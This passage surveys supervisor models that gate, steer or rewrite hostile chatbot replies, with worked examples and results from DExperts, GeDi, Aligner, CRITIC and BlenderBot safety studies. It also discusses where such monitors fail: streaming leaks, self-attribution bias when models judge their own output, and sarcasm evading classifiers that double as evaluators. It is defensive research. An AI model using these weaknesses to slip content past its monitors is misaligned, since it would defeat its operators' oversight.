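Real models show this pattern strongly, at least for the related matter of sentiment. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 write 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts and labelled them with a sentiment classifier. They collected 2,500 prompts for which all 25 continuations were negative. If each continuation had been equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected number of such prompts would have been 0.003.

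Extra drafts therefore help a chatbot least when its main model is already replying with hostility, which is when they are most needed. The supervisor may then receive sixteen versions of the same retort. A developer could vary the drafts by giving the main model a different instruction for each, such as "answer only the question about the order" for one of them. Otherwise the system also needs a gate that can reject the best draft when even that one is hostile.

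Writing the drafts takes the most computation. Four drafts take roughly four times the computation of one, but the computers can write them at the same time, so the wait needn't be four times as long.

### Guided decoding

Guided decoding acts earlier, before the next word exists. In DExperts, two small models help the main model choose each token. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, the expert, on public comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the other, the anti-expert, on comments that at least half the annotators had. At each step the new probabilities are

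P̃ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z is the main model's list of raw scores, one for every possible next token. The expert's scores are z⁺ and the anti-expert's are z⁻. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and Liu and colleagues used 2.0 for toxicity. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. An equivalent form is easier to calculate by hand:

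P̃ is proportional to P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

where P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the main model, the expert and the anti-expert give to a token.

Suppose the main model has begun its reply to the angry customer with "Maybe", and only two words can follow. "Learn" leads towards the insult, and "the" leads towards "the form lists a medium". With invented probabilities and α = 2:

| | "learn" | "the" |
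|---|---|---|
| Main model, P | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Expert, P⁺ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Anti-expert, P⁻ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ratio P⁺ / P⁻ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| P × ratio² | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| New probability | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The chance of "learn" falls from 60% to 14%. With α = 1 it would fall only to 33%, and with α = 0 it would stay at 60%, because the small models would have no effect. A higher α also makes the text less fluent, because it gives more weight to small models that write worse than the main one.

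The example favors the method, because "Learn" is an innocuous word and an anti-expert trained mainly on crude comments may not assign it a higher probability than the expert does. To reduce belittling replies, a developer would want an anti-expert trained on condescending comments. That might not take much data, since Liu and colleagues substantially reduced toxicity with about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning.

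Before applying the formula, the method also discards tokens to which the main model assigns a low probability. This keeps the small models from introducing nonsense, but it limits them to choosing among the main model's most likely tokens. If all of those lead to a hostile reply, steering can't prevent it.

GeDi, which Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, developed at Salesforce, uses one small model in two roles. It predicts each next token once as if the text were of the desired kind, such as polite, and once as if it were of the undesired kind. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into the probability that the text so far, plus a candidate token, is polite. With equal starting odds,

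P(polite | text) = P(text | polite) / (P(text | polite) + P(text | rude))

GeDi multiplies the main model's probability for each candidate token by the probability, raised to a power above 1, that the reply up to and including that token is non-toxic. It needs only two predictions per step to do this for all candidates, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to judge each of 20,000 or more tokens separately. Unlike the DExperts ratio, which compares only the next token, GeDi's probability depends on the whole reply so far, so several mildly snide words can together lower it.

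### Delay and replies shown word by word

Every supervisor takes some time to run. GeDi raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds when a model with 345 million parameters guided one with 1.5 billion. GPT-2 alone took 0.094 seconds to generate a continuation of up to 20 tokens, and DExperts raised this to 0.186 seconds with its smallest helper models and 0.334 with its largest. The relative slowdown should shrink when the main model is much larger than its helpers.

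Guided decoding lets the user watch the reply appear, as most chatbots do, but choosing among drafts doesn't, because the program can't release a word until it has chosen one. A gate can be used with streaming, but *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) points out that streaming is a series of irreversible releases, so a check on the complete text may come after the user has read the offending part. The shop could instead hold back every reply until the check is done, but a 200-token reply at 20 milliseconds per token would then leave the customer looking at an empty box for four seconds.

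Checking each token lets the supervisor stop a reply much sooner. Suppose the score is 0.1 after "Maybe", 0.3 after "Maybe learn" and 0.8 after "Maybe learn to read". The program withholds "read", and the customer sees "Maybe learn to" followed by a stock apology, which is odd but harmless. This works only if the rest of the software stops the reply as soon as it is flagged. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, an implementation error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply, which would be more than enough for the whole nine-word insult about the form.

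Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, compromise by checking replies one sentence at a time. A buffer holds each sentence while the guard judges the reply so far and the main model writes the next sentence, so the user waits mainly for the first one. Across five safety benchmarks, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point, and that figure was 15.2% on one benchmark. The draft about the form is a single sentence, so the buffer would hold all of it.

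A streaming gate that checks a reply after every sentence has more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless reply of ten sentences has a 9.6% chance of at least one. A threshold that works well on complete replies may therefore be far too low for a streaming gate.

The guard must also keep pace with the main model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this as the guard's time per decision divided by the main model's time per token. If this ratio is below 1, the guard decides before the next token is due. A higher ratio slows the reply to the guard's speed, so a guard that needs 30 milliseconds per decision would stretch the four-second reply to about six. *PGuard* (2026) reduces the extra work by scoring internal signals that the main model already computes to predict the next token.

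### Context and control

A supervisor model needs the conversation as well as the reply. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* instructs developers to include the user's message whenever Llama Guard judges a reply, and Anthropic replaced its separate checks on inputs and outputs with a classifier that receives both. To judge tone, a supervisor also needs the operator's instructions. "You again? I was hoping for a better class of drinker" is hostile from a bank's chatbot but appropriate from a sarcastic bartender character the user chose.

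More context can also weaken guided decoding, because the small models tend to continue the conversation's tone, as the main model does. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive sentiment, 94% of continuations were positive after neutral prompts, but only 36% were positive after prompts that had always led to negative continuations. After ten abusive exchanges, the expert model may likewise assign a high probability to a hostile reply.

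The main practical advantage of supervisors is that a developer can adjust them without changing the main model. The shop can quickly raise a gate's threshold, rewrite its policy, or switch it off if customers complain about stock replies. It can run the same main model behind a strict gate for complaints and a looser one for a joke-telling mascot. A gate that reads only text can also stay in place when the shop switches to another company's model. Guided decoding is less portable because it needs access to the main model's token probabilities, as well as helpers that divide text into the same tokens. A probe depends on one model's internal signals, so a new main model generally needs a new probe.

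Because a supervisor is separate from the model, it is also easy to leave out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the tone it learned in training, but a supervisor protects users only if the operator has installed one.

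## How can a supervisor model criticise and rewrite replies?

A rewriter corrects a hostile draft, so the customer can still get an answer. If a gate blocks "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me" instead, the customer gets a stock apology and still doesn't know why the order was wrong. Many rewriters use the cycle of critique and revision that produces training data in Constitutional AI, but they run it at inference time, while the customer waits.

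### The loop

The main model writes a draft, y₀, in reply to the conversation x. A critic reads both and writes a critique, c₀. The main model, or a separate rewriter, then produces a revision from all three, and the cycle can repeat:

yᵢ₊₁ = revise(x, yᵢ, cᵢ)

A stopping rule ends the loop, usually when a hostility score falls below a threshold or after a fixed number of rounds. With invented scores and a threshold of 0.1, the loop might go like this for the angry customer:

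| Version | Reply | Score | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me." | 0.80 | Implies that the customer can't read |
| First revision | "You should have checked the form, which lists a medium." | 0.30 | Still scolds the customer |
| Second revision | "The form lists a medium, so the warehouse sent a medium." | 0.04 | None, so the loop stops |

The final version removes the insult and keeps the draft's one useful point, that the shop followed the form. It also adds the size, which requires access to the order. A rewriter given only the draft would have to leave the size out or invent it.

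A stopping rule based only on hostility can accept a useless reply. "I'm sorry you're upset!" would probably score lower for hostility than any reply in the table, but it gives the customer no information. The critic should therefore also check that the revision still answers the question.

The loop is also slow. This short example takes five model calls after the draft, three for critiques and two for revisions. A model trained to rewrite replies can revise the draft in one call.

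### Rewriting in a single pass

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *SafeConv*, trained a small rewriter on Chinese social media dialogues. Annotators reviewed 160,000 of them. Where a reply was unsafe, they marked the offending words and wrote a safe alternative. In one example, a user wants to punch Bill for eating a doughnut, and the chatbot calls the user a fool and adds that the matter is too trivial to fight over. The rewritten reply calls the user "too impulsive" instead of a fool and keeps the advice, whereas a canned response would have changed the subject to cats.

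The system has a checker that flags unsafe replies, a tagger that marks the offending words, and a rewriter that receives the conversation and the flagged reply. When the researchers hid the tagged words, the checker rated as safe 85.8% of the replies it had previously flagged, so the offence usually lay in a few words. But implied insults, such as the remark about reading the form, contain no single rude word. Another example is a chatbot recommending cockroaches to a user who asks for something delicious. In such cases, annotators usually had to mark a whole clause or sentence.

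Across four chatbots, rewriting reduced the number of replies that the checker flagged by 60–68%. The researchers then trained the rewriter further by reinforcement learning, with the checker's score as the reward, and the reduction rose to 80–86%. The checker's results may overstate this improvement because the rewriter was trained on its score, but human labels followed a similar pattern. People judged 92.6% of a sample of replies unsafe before rewriting, 36.5% after it and 9.7% after the extra training.

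The rewriter worked better when it could read the user's message. For the largest chatbot, about 160 flagged replies remained when it could and about 255 when it couldn't. Sometimes the rewriter failed by copying the unsafe reply unchanged. At other times it deleted one word but left the reply contemptuous, turning "He is such a stupid person" into "He is such a person". The checker also caught only 71.7% of unsafe replies in testing, and the rewriter never received the rest.

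The annotators also sometimes set a low standard for a safe reply. In one example, a user has lost a wallet and the chatbot answers "You are really stupid". The annotators' alternative, "You are so careless!", is milder but still belittles the user. A rewriter trained on such examples will learn to tone insults down without always removing them.

### Aligner

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, did without a checker. Their rewriter reads every draft and decides how much of it to change.

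They trained it on about 50,000 triples, each with a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Open-weight models wrote the original answers. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators corrected them according to principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and left good answers as they were. The training loss is

L = −log μ(y_c | y_o, x)

where μ is the probability that Aligner assigns to the corrected answer after reading the question and the original. This is ordinary fine-tuning with the draft added to the context.

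If π(y | x) is the probability that the main model writes draft y, the probability that the combined system gives the user the answer y_c is

π′(y_c | x) = Σ μ(y_c | y, x) × π(y | x), summed over all possible drafts y

Suppose the main model writes the insult 30% of the time and the calm sentence about the medium 70% of the time. If Aligner changes the insult to the calm sentence 90% of the time and leaves the calm sentence unchanged 98% of the time, the customer gets the calm sentence with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.98, or about 96%.

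Nobody can add up every possible draft, but training doesn't require it. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so

−log π′(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ(y_c | y_o, x) − log π(y_o | x)

The last term depends only on the main model, so lowering Aligner's loss lowers an upper bound on the whole system's loss. This does not require access to the main model's weights, which is why a single Aligner can work with many models, including ones that a developer can reach only through a company's online service.

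Aligner is first trained to copy, in a warm-up stage where the "corrected" answer in each example is the original answer. It then only has to learn from later examples where to change the draft. The warm-up improved the final results in tests. Copying is especially important when the aim is to reduce hostility, because hostile drafts are so rare that a careless rewriter would mostly change good replies.

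To measure the gains, GPT-4 and human annotators compared corrected answers with the originals:

gain = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

If there are no draws, a gain of 24% means that the corrected answer won 62% of the comparisons. It doesn't mean that there were 24% fewer harmful replies.

In the version of the paper from late May 2024 or later, the Aligner with 7 billion parameters raises harmlessness by an average of 23.8% across 11 main models. The average gain in helpfulness is 68.9% in the abstract but 21.9% in the results section. The higher figure matches the average for empathetic conversation and dialogue summaries, and the lower one matches the average for two sets of safety prompts. The lower figure is the fairer guide to how helpful Aligner's corrections are when a conversation becomes difficult.

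The empathy test comes closest to measuring tone. In its prompts, people describe feelings such as anger, sadness and embarrassment. The gain averaged 82.5%, but was only 27.7% for GPT-4. A small rewriter can apparently make replies much warmer, but the prompts presumably didn't include insults aimed at the chatbot.

Aligner improved harmlessness less in models that already had thorough safety training. On the two safety sets, the gains were 47.0% and 70.7% for Alpaca 7B, which had no such training, but only 2.4% and 4.1% for Llama 2 70B Chat. Most commercial chatbots today have had far more safety training than either model.

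Ji and colleagues also tried constitutional prompting, in which the main model revises its own answers using Constitutional AI's instructions, without any extra training.

| Main model | Helpfulness, constitutional prompts | Helpfulness, Aligner | Harmlessness, constitutional prompts | Harmlessness, Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0% | +17.5% | +9.7% | +26.9% |
| Alpaca 2 7B | +20.0% | +36.6% | +24.1% | +58.9% |
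| Beaver 7B | +5.0% | +15.4% | +7.7% | +9.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −0.5% | +17.8% | +27.4% | +19.5% |

Aligner did better in six of the eight comparisons. This is not very surprising for the three small models, since Aligner had learned from corrections by GPT-4 and by people, while the prompted models had only their own abilities. The harmlessness gain for GPT-4 is more impressive because a much smaller model produced it. None of the eight comparisons tests Aligner against a model that has gone through constitutional training.

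Aligner's main drawback is delay. It needs the finished draft before it can start, so the customer sees nothing while the main model is writing.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortens the wait for a corrected reply by working one sentence at a time. The main model writes a sentence, a small rewriter copies or corrects it, and the main model continues from the result. The rewriter was trained on single sentences that larger models had revised under the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good."

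Correcting a reply early should also help with hostility, because a model copies the tone of its own earlier sentences. A model that has just written the insult about reading the form is more likely to add another jab, while one that has written "The form lists a medium, so the warehouse sent a medium" is more likely to offer to exchange the item. One early correction could make several later ones unnecessary, although the researchers did not test this for tone.

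A rewriter with 2 billion parameters made Llama 2 70B Chat's replies up to 36.0% more harmless. This gain is far larger than the original Aligner's with the same model, but the results come from separate tests in two papers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The helpfulness gain is harder to interpret because the abstract gives a maximum of 41.2% and the results section gives 76.1%.

Helpfulness also began to fall after many rounds of correction, even as harmlessness kept rising, because the replies became too wordy. A rewriter meant only to remove hostility could avoid this by leaving neutral sentences unchanged, since trying to improve them always adds words.

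### Does the critic have to be a separate model?

If the main model criticises its own drafts, the developer doesn't have to run a second model. But whatever led the model to write an insult may also lead it to approve the insult.

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT continue 1,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times each. In one set-up, Perspective scored each continuation for overall toxicity and for particular kinds of toxicity. A program turned the highest score for a particular kind into a critique, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult", and ChatGPT rewrote the text in response. This continued until overall toxicity fell below 10%, for at most four rounds. In another set-up, ChatGPT estimated the scores itself.

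| | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.325 | 19.2% |
| Critiques based on Perspective | 0.173 | 4.0% |
| ChatGPT's own critiques | 0.339 | 22.3% |

ChatGPT's own critiques made its text slightly worse, and an older OpenAI model showed the same pattern. When Perspective supplied the critiques, it also graded the results, and rewriting continued until its score was low, so low final scores were to be expected. The experiment shows that the ChatGPT of early 2023 was poor at predicting Perspective's scores. It is weaker evidence that the model couldn't recognise rudeness, and it provides little evidence about implied insults, which Perspective tends to miss.

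A compromise is to combine the main model's own criticism with that of other models. Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *N-Critics*, did this with several open-weight models and cut the average toxicity of one of them, Wizard-13B, from 0.213 to 0.068. Gains levelled off beyond four critics. The 0.068 can't be compared with the 0.173 listed beside it for CRITIC, because 0.068 is a mean and 0.173 is an average of worst cases. The researchers also warn that critics with a shared bias could pass it on to the revised text.

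One of their examples shows how a rewrite can lose the point of the original. The original text was a complaint, with a swear word, that automated phone lines don't care about customers' frustrations. The revision scored only 0.035 for toxicity, but it ended by describing a service "designed to make us feel valued". Unless that phrase was ironic, the revision removed the complaint along with the swearing.

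Later work suggests that the critic's role in the conversation matters, as well as which model it is. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open-weight models the same mistake in two places, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

Tsui measured models' "blind spot", the percentage by which their recovery rate falls when a mistake is their own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, and the average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge they needed but weren't using it. Tsui tested mainly arithmetic and logic, and the results may not apply to tone. If they do, a model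 could criticise its own draft much better when the program presents the draft in a new conversation as somebody else's.

Similarly, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten frontier models tended to rate the same output more favourably when the prompt implied that it was their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just taken. These tests involved code and computer use.

A different model may be biased too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured text from models of their own family. But the bias varies a great deal, so a developer would need to test the particular critic. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

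*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can find and rewrite toxic text without an outside classifier. In its tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless sentences and missed none of the toxic ones. Each model found and rewrote toxic passages in its own text, and was then trained on the results. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 26.8% to 11.4%. A rival method that used Perspective to find the toxicity reached 14.4%, even though Perspective also graded both methods. A supervisor would detect and rewrite toxic text in the same way, although the paper used these steps for training.

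CRITIC's result probably no longer holds for open toxicity, and a second model may be unnecessary. It still seems wise to have the critic read the draft in a separate conversation, with the exchange so far included as a transcript. The critic would then be less likely to defend the draft as its own or copy the tone of the quarrel.

### Correctors attached to the main model

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, give the main model separate roles without running a second full model. They use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a program can switch on and off. An adapter changes a weight matrix W₀ to

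W = W₀ + AB

where A and B are long, thin matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With A only eight columns wide and B eight rows high, the two together contain about 65,500, or 0.4% as many.

One adapter, the router, classifies the draft as harmless or as one of six kinds of harm: profanity, violence, social bias, sexual content, unethical behaviour, or general harm. A corrector trained for that kind of harm then rewrites the draft. Threats would come under violence, but the remark about reading the form fits only the general category, if any.

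The router's F1 score was above 80% in the best cases, and a router built on a 2-billion-parameter model did at least as well as an untuned model six times its size. The correctors were less successful. The table gives the share of profane replies in one dataset for which a judge model preferred the corrected version to the original. Each cell has figures from two judge models.

| | Granite 2B | Granite 8B |
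|---|---|---|
| Untuned model told to correct the reply | 100% / 88% | 100% / 94% |
| Trained corrector alone | 100% / 85% | 100% / 91% |
| Router and trained correctors | 91% / 86% | 84% / 83% |

Training a special corrector brought no benefit here. The router's mistakes probably explain some of the lower figures in the last row. Across all kinds of harm, the untuned Granite models also did about as well as the trained correctors. An ordinary model with a clear instruction may therefore already rewrite replies well enough for a developer, although beating an obviously bad reply is an easy test.

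The adapters' main advantage is speed. As a language model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token. A separate supervisor has to process the whole conversation again to compute its own results, which takes longer as the conversation grows. These adapters change the weights only for tokens after a trigger phrase, so they can reuse the main model's stored results. In five-turn conversations, the wait for the first token stayed constant, while with ordinary adapters it grew with the length of the conversation. This would be useful against hostile replies, which are more common late in long conversations.

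The design requires access to the main model's weights, so a business that pays for access to a closed model can't normally use it. It also applies only one corrector to each reply, so if a reply both swears at a customer and threatens them, one of the two faults may remain.

### Advice before the next reply

A supervisor can also advise the main model before it writes its next reply. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor called EmoGuard, which reads the conversation every three turns. One component looks for signs of distress, another looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where to take the conversation. A fourth combines their findings into short advice for the main model. For the shop, the advice might be "Explain what the form says and offer an exchange. Don't comment on the customer's manners."

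Advising the main model can be faster than correcting its replies, because the program doesn't have to hold back or rewrite any of them. But the main model may not follow the advice, and a hostile reply sent between two checks reaches the user unchanged.

Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard on role-play characters from Character.AI, a site where users chat with invented personalities. GPT-4o played patients with mental health problems and filled in a depression questionnaire before and after each conversation. A harsh or aggressive tone from the character was one of the common factors in conversations after which patients' scores worsened. With EmoGuard, the share of patients whose scores worsened by at least five points out of 27 fell from 9.4% to zero when the character was a domineering chief executive, and from 4.2% to zero when it was a demon.

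These numbers are small. In the researchers' earlier test, each character had 24 conversations with depressed patients, so 4.2% would be a single conversation. The same two characters had rates of 29.2% and 8.3% in that test, also without EmoGuard, so the baseline varied more than twofold. In the one reply the paper prints before and after, the chief executive drops the harsh wording but still sounds like himself. An operator running a sarcastic bartender character would want the same result, but the study did not count hostile replies and involved no real users.

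## Which approach does better when both are tested side by side?

Most studies test either constitutional training or a supervisor model by comparing results with and without it. These results are weak evidence about which approach is better, because the studies use different models, prompts and judges. A few teams have tested both approaches on the same main model. The supervisor did better in the most thorough of these comparisons, but later results are mixed.

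### Facebook's two kinds of safer chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) started with BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot trained on Reddit threads and then on friendlier conversations. They tried two main ways of making it less offensive.

The two-stage chatbot has a separate classifier that reads both the user's message and BlenderBot's draft reply. If the classifier flags either one, the chatbot discards the draft, asks "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggests one of 1,087 harmless topics at random. The researchers also considered a stock reply that apologises for not knowing what to say and thanks the user for sharing.

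For the "baked-in" chatbot, the researchers used the classifier to edit the training data, a form of distillation, rather than running it at inference time. Wherever it flagged a message or the human reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained BlenderBot on the edited data in the usual way. In one example, a person writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and gets the reply "I accept that I hate you too." The edited reply suggests talking about Party City.

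The researchers adjusted how cautious the baked-in chatbot was by changing how often the edited examples appeared in training. It changed the subject in 0.2% of its replies to Reddit threads at the lowest setting and in 66.1% at the highest, which they chose for the human tests.

### 5,784 attempts to provoke a chatbot

To collect realistic provocations, Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with various bots for 14 turns and goad them into saying something offensive. The workers marked each of the bot's replies as safe or unsafe, and other people checked the labels. This produced 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

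The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of inoffensive ones. The Lancaster parking study lacked this kind of direct evidence. The odds of an offensive reply also rose by about 15% with each utterance. Xu and colleagues think the workers were finding each bot's weak points, though the bots may also have been copying an increasingly nasty tone.

However, not all offensive replies are hostile. A bot that agrees with a user's contempt for old people gives an offensive reply without attacking the user. Early on, many workers swore at the bots, which existing classifiers caught easily. New instructions suggested that workers ask open questions about sensitive topics, and these drew out more offensive replies.

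### The supervisor's lead

The researchers set aside 180 dialogues for the final test and had every system reply to them. Three people judged the safety of each reply. In a separate test, people compared two bots' friendly conversations and said which bot they would rather talk to for a long time.

| System | Acceptable replies to provocation | Chosen over plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | |
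| Baked-in, standard classifier | 75.6% | 46% |
| Two-stage, standard classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Baked-in, classifier with extra machine-labelled data | 78.3% | 49% |
| Two-stage, classifier with extra machine-labelled data | 83.9% | 51% |
| Two-stage, classifier trained on the provocation dialogues | 94.4% | 47% |

With the standard classifier, the two-stage chatbot gave 157 acceptable replies out of 180, and the baked-in one gave 136. Treating the two sets of replies as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 percentage points for the difference. With the second classifier, the two-stage chatbot led by only ten replies, which could be chance. There is no baked-in result to compare with the 94.4%, and the classifier used for that result was also trained on the same kind of dialogue as the test.

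The classifier probably leads partly because it checks the actual draft, whereas the baked-in model must generalize from edited training conversations to new provocations. The test also favors a supervisor that changes the subject, because a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding counts as acceptable even when it is irrelevant. The experiment therefore compares two ways of being evasive and doesn't show whether a model trained to answer abuse calmly would do better or worse than either.

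None of the preferences in the table differs significantly from 50%, so neither approach seems to have made the chatbot duller. But these conversations were friendly, so the chatbots rarely changed the subject and people had little to object to. The two-stage chatbot with the standard classifier changed the subject in only 2.6% of its replies, and the matching baked-in one never did. People did prefer plain BlenderBot, by 60% to 40%, to a baked-in version that used the stock apology.

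### Should safety be a separate layer?

Xu and colleagues' main argument for a separate classifier is that any improvement to it carries over to the chatbot immediately. Their results support this, as switching to the classifier trained on provocation raised the share of acceptable replies from 87.2% to 94.4% without any change to BlenderBot.

They give several arguments against using a separate classifier. Two models are harder to share and deploy than one and need more computing power, and anyone who downloads them can leave the classifier out. They also argue that, in the long run, a chatbot should understand that what it is saying is unsafe. Finally, they warn that the classifier can raise false alarms and miss unsafe text. This problem also affects their baked-in model, because the same classifier decided which training examples to edit.

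The simplest training method would be to delete offensive text from the data. The researchers argue that this leaves a model unprepared for abuse, because it has never seen an insult or a good answer to one. Chatbots of that generation also often copied or agreed with whatever the user wrote, so a model trained only on polite text might repeat the customer's "useless machine" back to the customer.

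Researchers compared two training methods on smaller versions of BlenderBot. They trained one model without any example in which a classifier had flagged the message or the reply. After this model was fine-tuned on friendly conversations, a classifier still flagged 6.8% of its replies to Reddit threads. The other, a "baked-in" model, kept many of the offensive messages in its training data but learned to respond by changing the subject. Its rate fell to 0.2% after fine-tuning that included extra examples of these subject changes. The two models were about equally good at ordinary conversation. Constitutional AI also keeps the provoking prompt and replaces only the reply, but its revised replies can address what the user said instead of changing the subject.

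### When the supervisor has to send one of the drafts

Two later studies favour training. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, had a BlenderBot with 400 million parameters reply to toxic comments from Wikipedia. Left alone, it tended to answer in kind. They compared three supervisors with their own design, DIRECTOR, which gives the main model a second output that rates every possible next token for toxicity. The chance of each token becomes

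P = (1/Z) × P_LM × (P_class)^γ

where P_LM is the main model's usual probability for the token, P_class is the probability that the text is acceptable with that token added, γ sets the strength of the steering, and Z makes the total equal 1. An independent classifier judged the replies.

| Method | Judged safe | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| Choosing among drafts | 74.6% | 0.25 |
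| Guided decoding (FUDGE) | 62.8% | 1.99 |
| Guided decoding, then choosing (PACER) | 73.1% | 3.73 |
| DIRECTOR, language model frozen | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| DIRECTOR, everything trained together | 90.3% | 0.32 |

DIRECTOR is a hybrid, because its training changes the model's weights and its second output steers the reply at inference time. The last two rows come close to separating these effects. Steering an unchanged language model gave 77.5%, and also training the model's own weights added about 13 points. People who read 150 replies from each system judged 107 of DIRECTOR's (71%) and 54 of plain BlenderBot's (36%) to be safe. They ranked the systems in the same order as the classifier did but were much stricter.

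Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, dropped the second output and put everything into training. Their method learns from replies labelled as bad. For each token of a bad reply, the training program draws an alternative from the model's own favourite predictions and applies the loss

L = log(1 + e^(s_bad − s_alt))

where the two s values are the model's raw scores for the bad token and the alternative. Suppose that after "Maybe" the model scores "learn" at 2 and "the" at 1. The loss is then 1.31. If training pushes the score for "learn" down to −2, the loss drops to 0.05 and there is little left to gain. The model also labels its way through a second round, in which a classifier sorts its new replies into good and bad and training repeats. Adolphs and colleagues report that this was the best method overall on three tasks, one of which was replying to the toxic Wikipedia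 comments. The rivals included all three supervisors and DIRECTOR, although they took the supervisors' scores from the earlier paper.

These results don't really contradict Facebook's. The two-stage chatbot could always discard a bad draft and switch to a topic such as paddleboarding. The supervisors here had to build a reply from what BlenderBot was likely to say, which left them few good options when its likely replies were toxic. A supervisor's success seems to depend heavily on whether it has something acceptable to send in place of a toxic reply.

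### A trained corrector against trained models

A rewriter can make its own replacement. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, left GPT-2 Large as it was and trained a second copy of it, the corrector, to rewrite its output up to three times. Aligner learned from corrections by people and stronger models, but this corrector learns from its own attempts. The training program collects many continuations of the same prompt, scores them with Perspective, and pairs each one with a less toxic one. It picks a pair (y, y′) for training with a probability proportional to

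exp(α × (v(y′) − v(y)) + β × s(y, y′))

Here v is higher for less toxic text, s measures how similar the two texts are, and α and β set their weights. The corrector therefore learns to make text much less toxic while changing little of it, which is what we would want for the sentence about the form too.

The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. The last column, perplexity, measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so a low figure suggests fluent writing.

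| Method | Type | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| GeDi | Guided decoding | 0.363 | 21.7% | 43.4 |
| DExperts | Guided decoding | 0.314 | 12.8% | 25.2 |
| PPO | Training | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | Training | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| Self-Correct | Trained corrector | 0.171 | 2.6% | 11.8 |

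Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model, here with toxicity as a penalty. Quark sorts the model's own outputs into bands by score, trains the model to write text that matches a given band's label, and then prompts it with the label of the best band.

The corrector's small lead over Quark may not be real. Welleck and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the Quark paper instead of running those methods again. Pozzobon and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for the same text could fall over time, and any such drop between the two papers would have made the corrector look better by comparison.

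The corrector also takes more compute to run, since each reply can require four passes instead of one. It is a supervisor only in the sense that it leaves the main model unchanged, and the researchers still had to train a second model just as large. But the corrector can be reused with other models. It cut toxicity on GPT-3 from 0.182 to 0.025 without further training, which is useful because few developers could have retrained GPT-3.

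The gap between guided decoding and everything below it in the table is much larger, but it has a problem of its own.

### When one classifier is both guide and yardstick

The corrector learned which rewrites were better from Perspective scores, and Perspective was also used to score the results. PPO and Quark also learned from toxicity scores, while DExperts learned from comments that people had labelled. The corrector, PPO and Quark were therefore trained on something much closer to the test measure, which may explain part of their lead over guided decoding.

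Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are hostile, and a supervisor model catches 80 of those and replaces them with harmless replies, so 20 hostile replies reach users. If the supervisor's own classifier is used to count them, it finds none, because the supervisor has already replaced everything that classifier can recognise. A second classifier that also catches 80% of hostile replies would find 16 of the 20 if its errors were independent of the supervisor's, but perhaps only two or three if both tend to miss sarcasm. Training against a classifier leads to the same undercount more gradually, because it only discourages replies that the classifier penalises. A sarcastic reply such as "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me" could survive either process and be missing from the results.

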